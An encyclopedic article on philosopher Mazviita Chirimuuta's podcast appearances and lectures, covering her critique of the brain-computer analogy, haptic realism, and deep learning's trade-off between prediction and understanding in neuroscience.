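# Mazviita Chirimuuta's podcast appearances and public talks on brains, computers and AI

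## Chirimuuta's background and record of public appearances

Mazviita Chirimuuta is a philosopher of neuroscience at the University of Edinburgh, best known for her work on the comparison between the brain and a computer. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts formulated one of the earliest versions of that comparison in 1943, and it still dominates research on how brains produce minds. Since 2020 Chirimuuta has discussed it in podcasts, lectures and festival debates. In these appearances she has also discussed what scientists gain by using artificial intelligence (AI) as a research tool, and whether AI systems could think or act as living things do.

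Chirimuuta's first degree was in philosophy and psychology. A final-year project with the vision scientist Tom Troscianko got her interested in laboratory work. In the early 2000s she did a PhD in vision science at Cambridge under David Tolhurst, studying how people see contrast. She returned to philosophy in 2005 with a postdoctoral position. In *BI 072 Mazviita Chirimuuta* (2020), an episode of Brain Inspired, a podcast on neuroscience and AI, she told the host, Paul Middlebrooks, that she had never liked to specialise. At sixteen, when British pupils choose between the sciences and the humanities, she studied both. She later taught in a department of history and philosophy of science at the University of Pittsburgh, where she had to give history classes and found that she enjoyed reading old neuroscience. Past science, she said, is not "a moving target". She moved to Edinburgh in August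 2020 and is a senior lecturer there.

Chirimuuta became a critic of comparing brains to computers only later in her career. As a student she learned two rival accounts of vision, David Marr's, which treats seeing as a series of computations, and James Gibson's, which treats it as part of an animal's interaction with its surroundings. In Brain Inspired's *BI 186 Mazviita Chirimuuta* (2024) she said that Marr's approach had made sense to her until recently. Her first book, *Outside Color*, used findings about the visual system to argue for the philosophical view that colours are relations between perceivers and their environment. She described her second book as partly "an argument with my former self", because in it she questions how philosophers draw on neuroscience.

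That second book is *The Brain Abstracted* (MIT Press, 2024), which the publisher also offers free online. In it Chirimuuta argues that the leading theories of neuroscience, from the reflex theory of the late nineteenth century to today's computational models, are attempts to simplify an organ too complex to grasp whole. Researchers simplify it by using mathematics, reducing it to parts and comparing it to machines. The resulting models are about a real brain, but they also reflect the choices scientists made in building them. She calls this view of scientific knowledge haptic realism, after the sense of touch. On this view, philosophers who read such models as literal descriptions of perception or decision-making are mistaking a convenient simplification for a fact about the mind.

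The book won the 2024 Nayef Al-Rodhan International Prize in Transdisciplinary Philosophy, which the Royal Institute of Philosophy administers. It also won the 2025 Lakatos Award for an outstanding book in the philosophy of science, which comes with £10,000 and a public lecture at the London School of Economics (LSE), according to Daily Nous' *Chirimuuta Wins 2025 Lakatos Award* (2025). The selectors called the book "strikingly ambitious and original", as quoted in the University of Edinburgh's *Philosophy lecturer's book wins second accolade* (2025). The philosopher Burnston (2024), in *Mazviita Chirimuuta's The Brain Abstracted*, judged it "a landmark work in the philosophy of neuroscience".

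### Neuron models, neural networks and language models

A neuron is a cell that receives signals from other cells and, when they excite it enough, sends out brief electrical pulses called spikes. A model of a neuron is a formula that takes the incoming signals and yields a prediction of how fast the cell will spike. One of the simplest multiplies each input *x* by a weight *w*, adds up the products, subtracts a threshold *θ* and counts any negative total as silence:

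*r* = max(0, *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ − *θ*)

Suppose three neighbouring points of an image feed a model cell, with weights of −1, 2 and −1 and a threshold of zero. A uniform brightness of 1 gives −1 + 2 − 1 = 0, and the cell does not respond. A bright line down the middle, with brightnesses of 0, 1 and 0, gives 2, and the cell responds. The formula describes a crude line detector. Tolhurst's group worked with more elaborate models of this kind.

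Such a formula differs from the living cell in two ways, which philosophers of science call abstraction and idealization. Abstraction means leaving details out of a description or model. The formula above, for example, omits the cell's energy supply. Idealization means knowingly describing something falsely to make the model workable, as when a physicist calculates how a block slides down a frictionless surface, though no such surface exists. One model can involve both. The weighted sum is idealized as well as abstract if a researcher uses it knowing that the inputs to a real neuron do not simply add up. The distinction matters for Chirimuuta's case because idealization makes a description false as it stands, however useful it is, and abstraction alone does not.

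An artificial neural network consists of many simulated units of this kind, with the outputs of one layer serving as the inputs of the next. Engineers do not choose the weights by hand. They begin with random ones, run the network on an example, measure the error *E* between its output and the right answer, and shift every weight a little in the direction that makes the error smaller:

*w* ← *w* − *η* · ∂*E*/∂*w*

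Here *η* is a small number that sets the size of the step. After a great many repetitions the network gives good answers, often on examples that were not in its training data. Deep learning is this kind of training applied to networks with many layers. Neuroscientists use it to model the brain, fitting a network to recordings so that it predicts how neurons will respond. Companies use it to make products that recognise faces or write text. Readers of Chirimuuta's remarks on deep learning need to know which use she means, because a network that explains a neuron poorly can still be an excellent product.

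A large language model is a deep network trained on an enormous body of text to predict the next word, or piece of a word, from the words before it. To produce a sentence, a program repeatedly runs the model, picks a word from its predictions and adds it to the text. Further training makes the model follow instructions and hold a conversation. OpenAI released ChatGPT, the chatbot that made these models familiar to the public, in November 2022. Chirimuuta's 2020 and 2021 appearances came before that, so her remarks about AI in them were not about chatbots like today's.

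### Podcasts, lectures and debates

Chirimuuta's first audiences were people who work on brains and learning. Middlebrooks, who trained as a neuroscientist, has recorded three full episodes with her. The second, Brain Inspired's *BI 114 Mark Sprevak and Mazviita Chirimuuta* (2021), also featured Mark Sprevak, a philosopher of mind at Edinburgh. For the podcast's hundredth-episode series, Middlebrooks asked past guests whether current terms and ideas are adequate for explaining the relation between brain and mind. Twenty-one of them answer in Brain Inspired's *BI 100.6 Special* (2021), where Chirimuuta's reply lasts under a minute and a half. She also gave an invited talk, *Your brain is like a computer* (2020), to the Learning Salon, a weekly forum on biological and artificial learning.

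Later titles mention artificial general intelligence (AGI). In *The Apparent Possibility of Artificial General Intelligence*, a talk at Umeå University in Sweden, Chirimuuta (2023) described AGI as technology meant to replicate the all-round intelligence of a human being. By October 2024 she had also appeared twice at HowTheLightGetsIn, a British festival of philosophy and music, to cast doubt on the prospects for AGI, as the University of Edinburgh (2024) noted when it published her episode of PPLS Perspectives. On that podcast, which comes from Edinburgh's school of philosophy, psychology and language sciences, she spoke with Kate Nave, a research fellow who criticises the idea that organisms are machines.

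The book led to further invitations. Carrie Figdor, a philosopher at the University of Iowa, interviewed her for New Books Network's *M. Chirimuuta, "The Brain Abstracted"*, which the podcast directory Metacast had listed by 12 March 2025. She was due to give a public lecture at Northeastern University London on 14 March 2025, according to PhilEvents' *The Annual Lecture in Culture and Technology at Northeastern University London* (2025). Mark Vernon talked with her about soul, mind and mechanistic thinking in The Realisation Festival Podcast's *The confidence to be human in an age of AI*; she is an adviser to the festival. The episode page is undated but describes her book as prize-winning, so it dates from 2024 or later. At the end of 2025, Thomas Spiteri interviewed her for *Mazviita Chirimuuta on Simplification in Neuroscience*, an episode of The HPS Podcast, which graduate students at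 the University of Melbourne developed for a general audience.

She has given two lectures under the main title "Apocalyptic Technology". The first was her Lakatos lecture, which LSE's *Lakatos Award Lecture 2025* (2025) dates to 28 November 2025 and which was scheduled to last an hour and a quarter. The second was part of a centenary series for general audiences. The Royal Institute of Philosophy's *Centenary Lectures to look back over 100 years of philosophy* (2025) lists it for 29 January 2026, followed by a conversation with Edward Harcourt, the institute's academic director. The Machine Learning Street Talk episode *Abstraction & Idealization* (2026) appeared on 23 January 2026. Tim Scarfe hosted the 54-minute episode, according to Stellar Moments' *The Brain Isn't a Computer, and That Matters More Than You Think* (2026), a page of podcast summaries. Her most recent major interview is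 with Cooperrider (2026), in *Why the brain is not a computer*, a November 2026 episode of the podcast Many Minds.

The table lists the main appearances in order. A dash means that the host or organiser states no figure. Lecture times are the scheduled ones.

| Date | Appearance | Host and audience | Length | Main subject | Transcript on the page |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 June 2020 | Brain Inspired, episode 72 | Paul Middlebrooks; neuroscience and AI listeners | 1 h 19 min | Prediction and understanding in brain models | Yes, machine-made |
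| 4 December 2020 | Chirimuuta's Learning Salon talk | Researchers on biological and artificial learning | — | The brain-computer analogy | No |
| 28 March 2021 | Brain Inspired, part 100.6 | Middlebrooks; same listeners | Her answer: 1 min 25 s | Whether the concepts for relating brain and mind are in place | No |
| 22 September 2021 | Brain Inspired, episode 114 | Middlebrooks, with Mark Sprevak; same listeners | 1 h 38 min | Computation and the mind | No |
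| 30 May 2023 | Chirimuuta's Umeå talk | University audience, in person and online | 1 h 30 min | Why people think AGI possible | No |
| Two occasions by October 2024 | HowTheLightGetsIn | Festival public | — | Doubts about AGI | — |
| 25 March 2024 | Brain Inspired, episode 186 | Middlebrooks; same listeners | 1 h 44 min | *The Brain Abstracted* | Yes, machine-made |
| 14 October 2024 (date of page) | PPLS Perspectives, from the University of Edinburgh | Kate Nave; university and public | — | *The Brain Abstracted* | No |
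| By 12 March 2025 | New Books Network | Carrie Figdor; readers of academic books | — | *The Brain Abstracted* and haptic realism | No |
| Undated, 2024 or later | The Realisation Festival Podcast | Mark Vernon; festival followers | — | Neuroscience, soul and mind in an age of AI | No |
| 28 November 2025 | Lakatos Award Lecture, LSE | Public, in person and online | 1 h 15 min | AI and the limits of science | No; recording online |
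| Recorded late 2025 | The HPS Podcast | Thomas Spiteri; general audience | — | Simplification in neuroscience | No |
| 23 January 2026 | Machine Learning Street Talk, *Abstraction & Idealization* | Tim Scarfe; AI listeners | 54 min | Abstraction, the computational mind, embodiment | Yes, by link |
| 29 January 2026 | London Lecture, Royal Institute of Philosophy | Edward Harcourt; general audience | — | Deep learning and whether nature is comprehensible | No |
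| 6 November 2026 | Many Minds, with Cooperrider | Listeners interested in human, animal and machine minds | 1 h 15 min | The brain-computer analogy, machine consciousness, mind uploading | No |

The machine-made transcripts garble names, including Chirimuuta's, but her arguments are still easy to follow. For some appearances, the only written record is a host's summary or an abstract, which is good evidence of the topic but much weaker evidence of how she qualified a claim or answered an objection.

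Her emphasis changed over these six years. In June 2020 she and Middlebrooks talked mainly about what neuroscientists gain and lose when they replace simple models of neurons with deep networks that predict better. In Umeå in 2023 she asked why most engineers and scientists believe AGI is possible. In the 2026 lecture she was interested in what deep learning reveals about science. The abstract in the Royal Institute of Philosophy's *Apocalyptic Technology* uses "apocalyptic" in its old sense of bringing a revelation, and the revelation is that scientists have relied on faith in a universe the human mind can comprehend. With Cooperrider that November she also discussed machine consciousness and the lower bounds of cognition. She was already interested in life in 2020, when she told Middlebrooks that nervous systems seemed to her an extreme version of what living cells do anyway, and that this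 made her doubt whether anything not made of living cells could have the same adaptive intelligence.

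## The brain-computer analogy as a way of simplifying the brain

Chirimuuta regards the brain-computer comparison as an analogy that many people have come to take literally. In the 2024 episode of Brain Inspired, she discussed it alongside the other two simplifying strategies in her book, mathematics and reduction.

### Mathematics, reduction and analogy

Even counting is a way of simplifying, because to count chickens, Chirimuuta said, a person has to decide to ignore the differences between them. Neuroscientists make the same decision when they count neurons or spikes. A count of spikes per second, for example, doesn't distinguish a cell that fires ten spikes in a single burst from one that fires ten at even intervals over the second. Chirimuuta also mentioned the state, from which statistics takes its name. A government can plan with figures for births, deaths and food consumption, though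 these leave out most of what goes on in the society.

Reduction means studying a system through its parts, or under conditions that exclude most influences. A mouse is too complicated to study all at once, so a researcher examines single neurons or liver cells and assumes that knowledge of the parts will add up to knowledge of the whole. Experimenters also simplify the animal's situation, for instance by restricting its movement. They simplify the animal too, by using inbred mice, which are more alike than wild ones and give more repeatable results. In Chirimuuta's view, a biologist who studies these mice is "working on a technology". She worries about philosophers who mistake the laboratory version of something for the thing itself. An experiment on decision-making isolates one kind of choice, but someone choosing what to buy in a shop is doing several other things at once, so the experiment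 may miss the core of what that person does.

An analogy uses something scientists understand well as a stand-in for something they do not. In the 2020 episode of Brain Inspired, Chirimuuta gave the example of water waves and sound waves. Scientists could see ripples spread across a pond but could not see sound travel through air. They noticed that sound behaved in some ways like the ripples, which gave them the beginnings of a theory of sound. The comparison helped even though air does not move up and down like the surface of a pond.

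In neuroscience, the computer takes the place of the pond. Engineers know how it works because they designed it, and they can describe a program without mentioning what the machine is made of. Researchers who treat a neuron as a device that turns inputs into outputs can likewise leave out most of its biology, as the weighted-sum formula does. Chirimuuta said the computer gave neuroscientists "an excuse to ignore lots and lots of the messy biological details". She thinks that ignoring them made real successes possible, but she complains that people later forgot the differences between brains and computers.

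### Technology before theory

Chirimuuta also argued in 2024 that scientists often understand a machine first and nature afterwards. Her main example was the steam engine, which engineers had working before physicists had thermodynamics, the theory of heat and energy. Physicists often wanted the theory so they could make engines more efficient, and the engines gave them a contained system in which they could track where energy went. Energy also moves around in nature, but in too uncontrolled a way for anyone to work out the laws there. She sees the same pattern in medicine and cognitive science. The discovery that certain drugs relieve psychosis led researchers to hypothesise that schizophrenia involves dopamine, and cognitive science took shape once there were computers to theorise about.

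The computer fits this pattern less well than the steam engine does. Alan Turing described his abstract computing machine in 1936, nearly a decade before engineers completed the first general-purpose electronic computers. Middlebrooks pointed out that ideas about neurons had also helped to inspire the computer. Chirimuuta answered that Turing's machine was a model of the calculations human clerks already did by hand, and that machines often take over work that people or animals did before. This is a good reason to think the computer did not begin as a theory of the brain, but it means that a human practice, not a machine, came before the theory.

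When Middlebrooks asked whether theory could come first, Chirimuuta said that too much had happened in the history of science for one clear answer. She was mainly objecting to the assumption that basic science always comes first and technology follows from it.

### The argument against taking the computer literally

Her remarks in the two interviews amount to an argument with two premises:

1. Brains are far more complex than the computational models that neuroscientists make of them.
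2. Those models succeed partly because experimenters and modellers have removed much of the complexity.

Therefore, the success of the models does not show that the brain is inherently a computer.

Few neuroscientists would deny that brains are more complex than models of them. A brain has billions of neurons, no two exactly alike, as Burnston notes in his review of Chirimuuta's book, and it never stops changing. Chirimuuta said that how someone treats a mouse one day can affect it long afterwards in ways the experimenter does not know about. Physics is easier in this respect, because an electron behaves the same whatever the colour of the laboratory blinds.

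However, the amount of detail in a brain does not show how much of it matters for thinking. A description of a desktop computer's program rightly leaves out physical details such as the hum of the fan. A defender of the computational view can say that most of the brain's biology is similarly irrelevant to thinking, and that a good model uncovers the simple process underneath. Chirimuuta used to think so, but she now asks what justifies this assumption, given that closer experiments keep revealing more complexity. Her question is fair, but it does not show that the assumption is false. According to the host's summary of her interview for New Books Network, the key issue is which details of the brain matter for its role in causing behaviour.

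There is better evidence that simplified conditions explain some of the models' success. The models Chirimuuta worked with as a student predicted responses to striped patterns well, but responses to natural images much less well. She mentioned a parallel in plants. Farmers want wheat and maize that behave the same way every year, so researchers who want to see how flexibly plants can behave have to study wild ones.

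Middlebrooks raised a harder case, the brain-computer interface, which lets a person with electrodes in the brain move a cursor without moving a hand. The electrodes pick up a very small proportion of the brain's activity, and a simple formula is enough to turn it into movement. Chirimuuta replied that the user has to learn to do this, as the brain adapts its signals until the cursor goes where the person wants. So the formula works partly because the brain has adjusted to it, and its simplicity does not come only from what scientists left out.

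If both premises are true, the conclusion follows. It removes a reason for believing that the brain is a computer, but it doesn't show that the brain is not one. This still matters to the debate over computationalism, the view that the brain literally computes and that its computations make it a mind, because Matteo Colombo and Gualtiero Piccinini defend that view in *The Computational Theory of Mind* partly by appealing to the success of computational modelling. To show that they are wrong about the brain, and not just about what the success of the models shows, Chirimuuta needs to identify a difference between brains and computers that rules out literal computing.

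### Whether the brain literally computes

In 2020 Chirimuuta described her opponent as someone who thinks the brain is a computer just as much as a desktop is. On this view both run algorithms, one in living tissue and the other in silicon, and the difference in material doesn't matter. She discussed computation with Mark Sprevak in the 2021 episode of Brain Inspired, which included segments on computations as descriptions and on how much of brain function is computation. After her book came out, Sprevak agreed with her in *Reinterpreting Neurocomputational Models* that computational models simplify the brain, but denied that this makes them mere analogies.

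Sprevak gave two examples from outside neuroscience. The first was a pocket calculator, which people say computes addition. Strictly speaking this is false, because addition covers every pair of numbers and the calculator handles only those with a limited number of digits. Yet if anything literally computes, a calculator does. The second was software. A programmer writes an algorithm in readable steps, and an optimizing compiler rewrites it for the machine, reordering steps, replacing calculations with stored tables and adding operations that may never prove useful. Although the result is often incomprehensible, engineers still say that the machine runs the programmer's algorithm, and they mean it literally. Sprevak concluded that idealization in brain models is not evidence that brains do not compute.

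In the comments below the post, Chirimuuta accepted that idealization alone proves nothing. But she said that people build calculators so that the physical causes inside them match the arithmetic closely enough to be useful, and she asked why anyone should think that evolution had worked like a computer engineer. Sprevak answered that natural selection could tune a brain to solve the problems of staying alive without any designer. The philosopher Mohan Matthen added that a device computes a sum if its physical states correspond to numbers in a systematic way and it moves between them as addition requires. A builder's intention is one way to settle which state corresponds to which number, but there may be others. Both replies seem right, so the absence of an engineer does not by itself show that the brain is not a computer.

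Chirimuuta then gave a stronger argument. Engineers design digital computers so that software is independent of hardware. Nothing in evolution requires the two to be separate, and what a part of a living thing does usually depends heavily on what it is made of. She compared brain models to weather simulations. A simulation can forecast a storm accurately, but nobody thinks that it reproduces one. She argued that anyone who believes a computational model could reproduce what a brain does, and not merely simulate it, has to believe that brains are unlike every other natural object in this respect, which she found implausible. But she limited the argument to digital computers and allowed that analogue ones, in which function depends more on physical structure, might resemble brains much more closely.

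This concession leaves her critics a good deal of room to argue that the brain computes. Burnston complains that her book pays no attention to analogue computation, although neuroscientists now readily describe the changing activity of populations of neurons as computation. These neuroscientists could accept everything she says about digital machines and still say that the brain computes. Danielle Williams makes a similar argument in a journal symposium on the book, which Haueis summarises in *Book Symposium on The Brain Abstracted*. Williams defends a version of computationalism in which part of cognition is computation, though the brain need not literally carry out the computations in scientists' models.

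Blake Richards and Timothy Lillicrap, in *The Brain-Computer Metaphor Debate Is Useless* (2022), argue that the dispute is about the meaning of the word "computer". Computer scientists use it for any physical machinery that could in principle compute everything that is computable, and by that definition the brain is literally a computer. In ordinary usage, a computer is a manufactured device that processes inputs in sequence, which the brain obviously is not. They recommend that researchers say which definition they are using and drop the argument. This sensible advice would end many quarrels, but it does not settle whether computationalism is true. A brain might be able to carry out any computation, as a person with a pencil and enough paper can, while its perceptions and feelings depend on some other property of the brain.

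The word "computation" can also be used so loosely that it isn't worth arguing over. In Brain Inspired's *BI 244 Marco Facchin* (2026), Middlebrooks complained that many neuroscientists call whatever the brain does computation. Facchin, a philosopher at the University of Antwerp, said that he was no longer sure what people meant when they called the mind a computer. He does understand the version he attributes to the psychologist Randy Gallistel, that the brain must contain something that works like the tape of a Turing machine, the strip on which the machine reads and writes symbols. Neuroscientists could look for such a thing and fail to find it, whereas no discovery could count against the claim that brains compute if computation is whatever the brain does.

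Facchin and a colleague, Farid Zahnoun, organised a workshop on alternatives to the computational view in June 2026. They expected about 20 submissions and received almost ten times as many. The University of Antwerp's programme (2026) lists a keynote by Chirimuuta, "Evidencing biological naturalism". Another keynote speaker, the neuroscientist Romain Brette, had just published a book on the subject. Middlebrooks (2026) reports in *Romain Brette reveals fundamental flaws in commonly assumed neuroscience concepts* that Brette thinks computation, coding and related notions are not enough to explain cognition.

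Chirimuuta is not alone in treating computational explanations as simplifications. A book by Michael Kirchhoff, which Maley discusses in *Comments on The Idealized Mind*, classes them as idealizations. In *How Computation Explains*, Richmond tries to account for why they are useful without first settling what it would take for the brain to be a computer. Neuroscientists and philosophers still disagree about whether and how brains compute. The neuroscientists Luiz Pessoa and Xaq Pitkow and the philosopher Luis Favela debated this, without Chirimuuta, in The Transmitter's podcast *Brains aren't computational machines, so what are they?*, published on 2 December 2026.

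### Formal idealism and haptic realism

In 2020 Chirimuuta distinguished two views of what the equations describe when a model of the brain predicts well. A formal realist thinks the mathematics is there in the brain whether or not anyone models it. On this view, the line-detecting cell really does compute a weighted sum, and any irregularities are noise. Chirimuuta is a formal idealist. She thinks the weighted sum can be a valid and useful description of the cell, but that scientists should not assume it is there in the cell itself. The irregularities they discard as noise may be a pattern that matters to the brain. She traced formal realism back to Pythagoras, who thought reality was made of numbers.

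In 2024 Chirimuuta contrasted her haptic realism with scientific realism, the view that well-supported theories describe the world as it is, independently of us. She compared the scientific realists' picture of science to looking through a perfectly clean window. Touch is different, because what someone learns about an object in the dark depends on how they handle it. Hands also change things, and biologists often study living systems in order to change them, for example to treat a disease. In an earlier post about her essay in a 2021 volume, she had similarly called science "a project of domestication".

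Chirimuuta's haptic realism rejects the idea that science gives a God's-eye view, free of any human standpoint. She still accepts that neurons exist and have many of the properties that experimenters measure. She also does not think that scientists can find whatever they like, since other researchers check their results. In *Making Things Simple, Making Simple Things*, she recognises that readers may wonder whether all models in neuroscience are therefore false or defective. She thinks that this worry comes from assuming scientific realism.

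Her critics doubt that the position is stable. Figdor, in *Why Does Simplification Rule Out Explanation?*, places it between scientific realism and pure constructivism, but much closer to constructivism. Coelho Mollo, in *From Explanatory Success to Cautious Realism*, thinks that successful explanations justify at least a guarded realism. Haueis reports that Zoe Drayson argued in the symposium that a realist can accept complicated and irregular theories, so the brain's complexity is no argument against realism. She also argued that practical interests may shape how scientists acquire knowledge without affecting whether it is true. A map made for collecting taxes, for example, can show field boundaries correctly. Alexandros Constantinou and colleagues found a tension in the idea of touch. Haptic realists say that scientists interact with real neurons, but also treat categories such as the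 "simple cell" of the visual system as patterns that scientists have partly made.

Burnston's objection is the hardest to answer. He points out that Chirimuuta states in her book, without qualification, that the real brain could not be a computer. If every scientific description reflects its authors' choices, so does the description of the brain as an organ whose function cannot be separated from its material. She would need some reason to regard that description as closer to the truth than the computational one. She is usually more careful in the podcasts, and the narrower claim that successful models do not prove computationalism survives this objection.

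### What neuroscientists should do differently

Middlebrooks found her arguments convincing and was not sure what to do about them. In the 2024 interview he said that one could read her as patting neuroscientists on the head and telling them to carry on with their little models, while destroying a belief precious to many of them, that they were coming to understand the real brain. She answered by reversing Karl Marx's complaint that philosophers had only interpreted the world when the point was to change it. Her book, she said, aims to interpret neuroscience, not change it. Neuroscientists can go on talking as if their models were literally true while they work. Her warnings are for philosophers, and for neuroscientists when they tell the public what their results mean for the mind.

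Later he asked whether accepting her view would change anything for him beyond how he interpreted his results. She supposed it would not. But she also said that neuroscientists who hope to discover the essential features of the brain systems behind mental capacities are going about it the wrong way, and that this might be bad news for them. A neuroscientist who believed that might well choose a different project, so her view could affect more than interpretation.

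She was also discouraging about using neuroscience to study the mind as dependent on the whole body and its surroundings. She is sympathetic to that idea, but thinks a rigorous model needs a boundary around the thing it describes, and that philosophy is probably a better place to develop the idea. She expected disagreement, and mentioned that her Edinburgh colleague Dave Ward was already writing a reply.

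In the symposium, Nicolás Hinrichs applied Chirimuuta's ideas to research in which scientists record the brain activity of a therapist and a patient at the same time and treat synchrony between the two as a sign that the therapy is working. He warned researchers not to let the measurement replace the harder question of what happened between the two people while their brains were synchronized.

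## Deep learning as a scientific tool that predicts without explaining

Chirimuuta's main example of what scientists may lose by using deep learning comes from her doctoral research. She described it to Middlebrooks in the 2020 episode of Brain Inspired. She also began her January 2026 lecture for the Royal Institute of Philosophy with it, using it to argue that some of nature may be too complicated for anyone to understand.

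### From striped patterns to natural images

The example concerns cells in the primary visual cortex, where signals from the eyes first reach the brain's outer layer. Tolhurst recorded from these cells in the 1970s to find out whether they act as linear filters. A linear filter is a weighted sum like the illustrative line detector described earlier, but with no cut-off at zero:

*L* = −*x*₁ + 2*x*₂ − *x*₃

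When two images are added together, a linear filter's output is the sum of its outputs for each. A line with brightnesses 0, 1 and 0 gives 2, an edge with brightnesses 0, 1 and 1 gives 1, and the two added together give 3. Any picture is a sum of simple striped patterns, so if the cells were linear, a researcher who had measured their responses to stripes could predict their responses to any other picture. Researchers still simulate cells this way. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, for example, computed such a sum for each of 200,000 images.

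By the 1990s it was clear that the cells were not quite linear, because each one's activity depended on other neurons more than anyone had expected. One remedy was divisive normalization, which David Heeger proposed in 1992. It divides a cell's filter output by the combined output of a group of cells. In simplified form:

*R* = *L* / (*σ* + *S*)

Here *S* is the total output of the group, including the cell itself, and *σ* is a constant. Suppose *σ* is 1, *L* is 2 and a line excites only our cell, so *S* is also 2. The response is 2/3. If the rest of the picture adds 3 to the neighbours' output, *S* rises to 5 and the response to the same line falls to 2/6, or 1/3. Interactions like this matter a great deal in natural images, which excite many cells at once.

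Tolhurst's group hoped that a few such adjustments would be enough for natural images. They had some success and published three articles, but Tolhurst was never happy with the results and kept tinkering. Chirimuuta found it curious that they were trying to describe such intricate cells with "trivially simple" models.

About 15 years later, while researching her second book, she found that many laboratories had turned to deep networks of the kind used for face recognition. She discusses several of these networks in the paper behind the podcast, *Prediction versus understanding in computationally enhanced neuroscience* (Chirimuuta, 2020). McIntosh and colleagues trained one on how retinal cells responded to 25 minutes of moving images. Even when the training images were white noise, like the snow on an untuned television, the network predicted responses to natural scenes fairly well, which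 earlier models could not do. Cadena and colleagues' networks outperformed the best earlier models of the primary visual cortex.

The many weights in such a network, unlike those of a line detector, do not represent anyone's idea about what the cell does. Researchers get accurate predictions without a formula they can read. When Chirimuuta emailed Tolhurst about this, he agreed that the new methods worked but said that using them "means giving up on science".

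### Understanding from models that are not true

Chirimuuta borrows a test of intelligibility from the philosopher Henk de Regt, who took it from the physicists Werner Heisenberg and Richard Feynman. A theory is intelligible to scientists if they can see roughly what follows from it without doing the exact calculations. The line detector passes, since anyone can see that brightening the middle point raises its output and brightening the sides lowers it. The makers of a trained network, however, usually have to run it to find out what it will do. Whether a theory passes also depends on who is using it, because training and experience can make a difficult theory intelligible.

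In her paper, Chirimuuta lists four features that made the older models intelligible. Researchers could draw them as wiring diagrams, they began from a stated hypothesis about the cells, their outputs were roughly proportional to their inputs, and their makers could write down the whole formula. The networks she examined have none of these features.

The intelligibility of a model is different from understanding of the thing in nature that it represents. On the factive view, a scientist understands something only if they have a true explanation of it. Chirimuuta holds a non-factive view, on which a model can give understanding without being true. She draws on the philosopher Angela Potochnik, who concludes from scientists' constant use of idealizations that their central aim in seeking knowledge is understanding, not truth. For Chirimuuta, understanding is a compromise between the complexity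 of nature and the limits of the human mind. A linear model can therefore help people understand the visual cortex even though its cells are not linear.

She therefore sees a trade-off between the simple models, which are intelligible but predict badly outside the laboratory, and the networks, which predict well but are not intelligible. She found the same pattern in research on the motor cortex, which helps control movement. For nearly three decades, researchers worked out intended arm movements by assuming that each neuron fires most for one preferred direction and adding up those directions, weighted by the neurons' firing rates. Networks now do this better, but their makers cannot say how intended speed, for instance, relates to firing.

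She expects the trade-off to last. Even if someone extracted the complete formula from a network, she argues, it would have too many terms for anyone to see what changing one of them would do. But she does not think the trade-off holds everywhere. Newton's mechanics is both intelligible and accurate. The trade-off arises when scientists want to predict how a system with many complicated interactions will behave under natural conditions.

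The weak point in this argument is the idea that a false model gives understanding because people can grasp it. The nineteenth-century reflex theory was easy to grasp too, and in 2020 Chirimuuta allowed that the classic models of vision might be abandoned as it was. She also suspected that they worked mainly because experimenters showed people and animals a grey screen with a small striped patch. A critic could say that such models explain responses to stripes but give only an illusion of understanding vision. Non-factivists answer that a false model can be true enough for a purpose. But the obvious way to check whether it is true enough is to see how well it predicts, so understanding may depend on prediction more than the trade-off suggests.

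Chirimuuta also told Middlebrooks that the argument assumes neurons compute, which she questions in her other work. Most of the argument holds without that assumption, because people can follow a short formula more easily than a huge network whatever neurons are doing. Her support for the non-factive view depends more on the assumption, because it requires the network to be closer than the formula to the truth about the cell's computation while giving less understanding. If there is no such computation, as her formal idealism allows, the network may just be a better predictor.

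### Control as a kind of understanding

Some neuroscientists have proposed that being able to control part of the brain is a way of understanding it. Pouya Bashivan, Kohitij Kar and James DiCarlo, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), put this into practice in 2019. According to MIT News' *Putting vision models to the test*, they began with networks trained to name the main object in more than a million images. They showed the same pictures to animals and to the network, and matched five to 40 neurons at a time in V4, an area in the middle of the visual system, with units in the network. The matched network then generated pictures meant to activate a chosen neuron as strongly as possible. *How well do models of visual cortex generalize*, a later analysis of the recordings, reports that three macaques each saw 640 grey-scale pictures of objects on natural backgrounds, dozens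 of times per picture.

The generated pictures did not look like natural objects, but on average they made the neurons about 40% more active than natural images did. In a harder test, the researchers tried to excite one neuron while keeping its neighbours quiet, and for most of the neurons tested they succeeded with little extra activity nearby. The models predicted exact responses to the generated pictures with about 54% accuracy, compared with nearly 90% for natural images. DiCarlo told MIT News that the models were already useful whether or not anyone understood how they worked.

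In a commentary that Chirimuuta discussed in her 2026 lecture, Aaron Batista and Konrad Kording compared this to how most people understand their cars, which they can predict and control without knowing how the parts work. They wondered whether understanding the brain through its parts was possible, and whether control might be a better goal for neuroscience.

In 2020 Chirimuuta called the experiment impressive, but she did not think control was what scientists had meant by understanding. "We can just redefine understanding," she said, but this would only change the word's meaning. Understanding something complicated means finding a simpler pattern underneath it. For example, recording from 100 neurons produces data in 100 dimensions, which nobody can picture. If the neurons' activity is correlated, researchers can sometimes describe it in about ten dimensions, or even three, and begin to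 see what is going on. She compared using a deep network to riding a bicycle every day without knowing how to fix it.

Middlebrooks suggested that control might be one of several kinds of understanding, and asked whether understanding would ever have a benchmark as prediction does. Chirimuuta answered that business managers like targets such as quarterly profit because these are easy to measure, but a company can fail if its managers ignore how well people work together. Most neuroscientists she knew wanted to understand the brain, and she didn't think they should give up that goal just because prediction is easier to score.

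She is right that control and understanding are different, but the experiment made neurons respond in new ways on purpose, which is strong evidence that the model captured something real about them. She grants in her own paper that a network can be used to answer questions about what a neuron would do if the picture were different, which on some accounts is a kind of explanation. But she argues that this doesn't explain why the neuron responds to some features and not others. She also exempts part of DiCarlo's work from the trade-off, because his group uses networks to represent the brain's anatomy as well as to predict its responses.

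### Belief in an intelligible universe

By 2026 Chirimuuta was asking why scientists had expected nature to be simple enough to understand. One neuroscientist, she said, has a sign on the desk saying that everything is "figure-outable". In her lecture for the Royal Institute of Philosophy, she traced this confidence to seventeenth-century theology, in which God had given the world a mathematical order and given people minds able to discover it. Galileo wrote that the universe is a book in the language of mathematics. He also thought that when people grasp a mathematical truth, their knowledge is as certain as God's, though God knows infinitely more. Newton held that nature is simple and "conformable to herself", so he expected the laws of motion for large bodies to hold for tiny ones.

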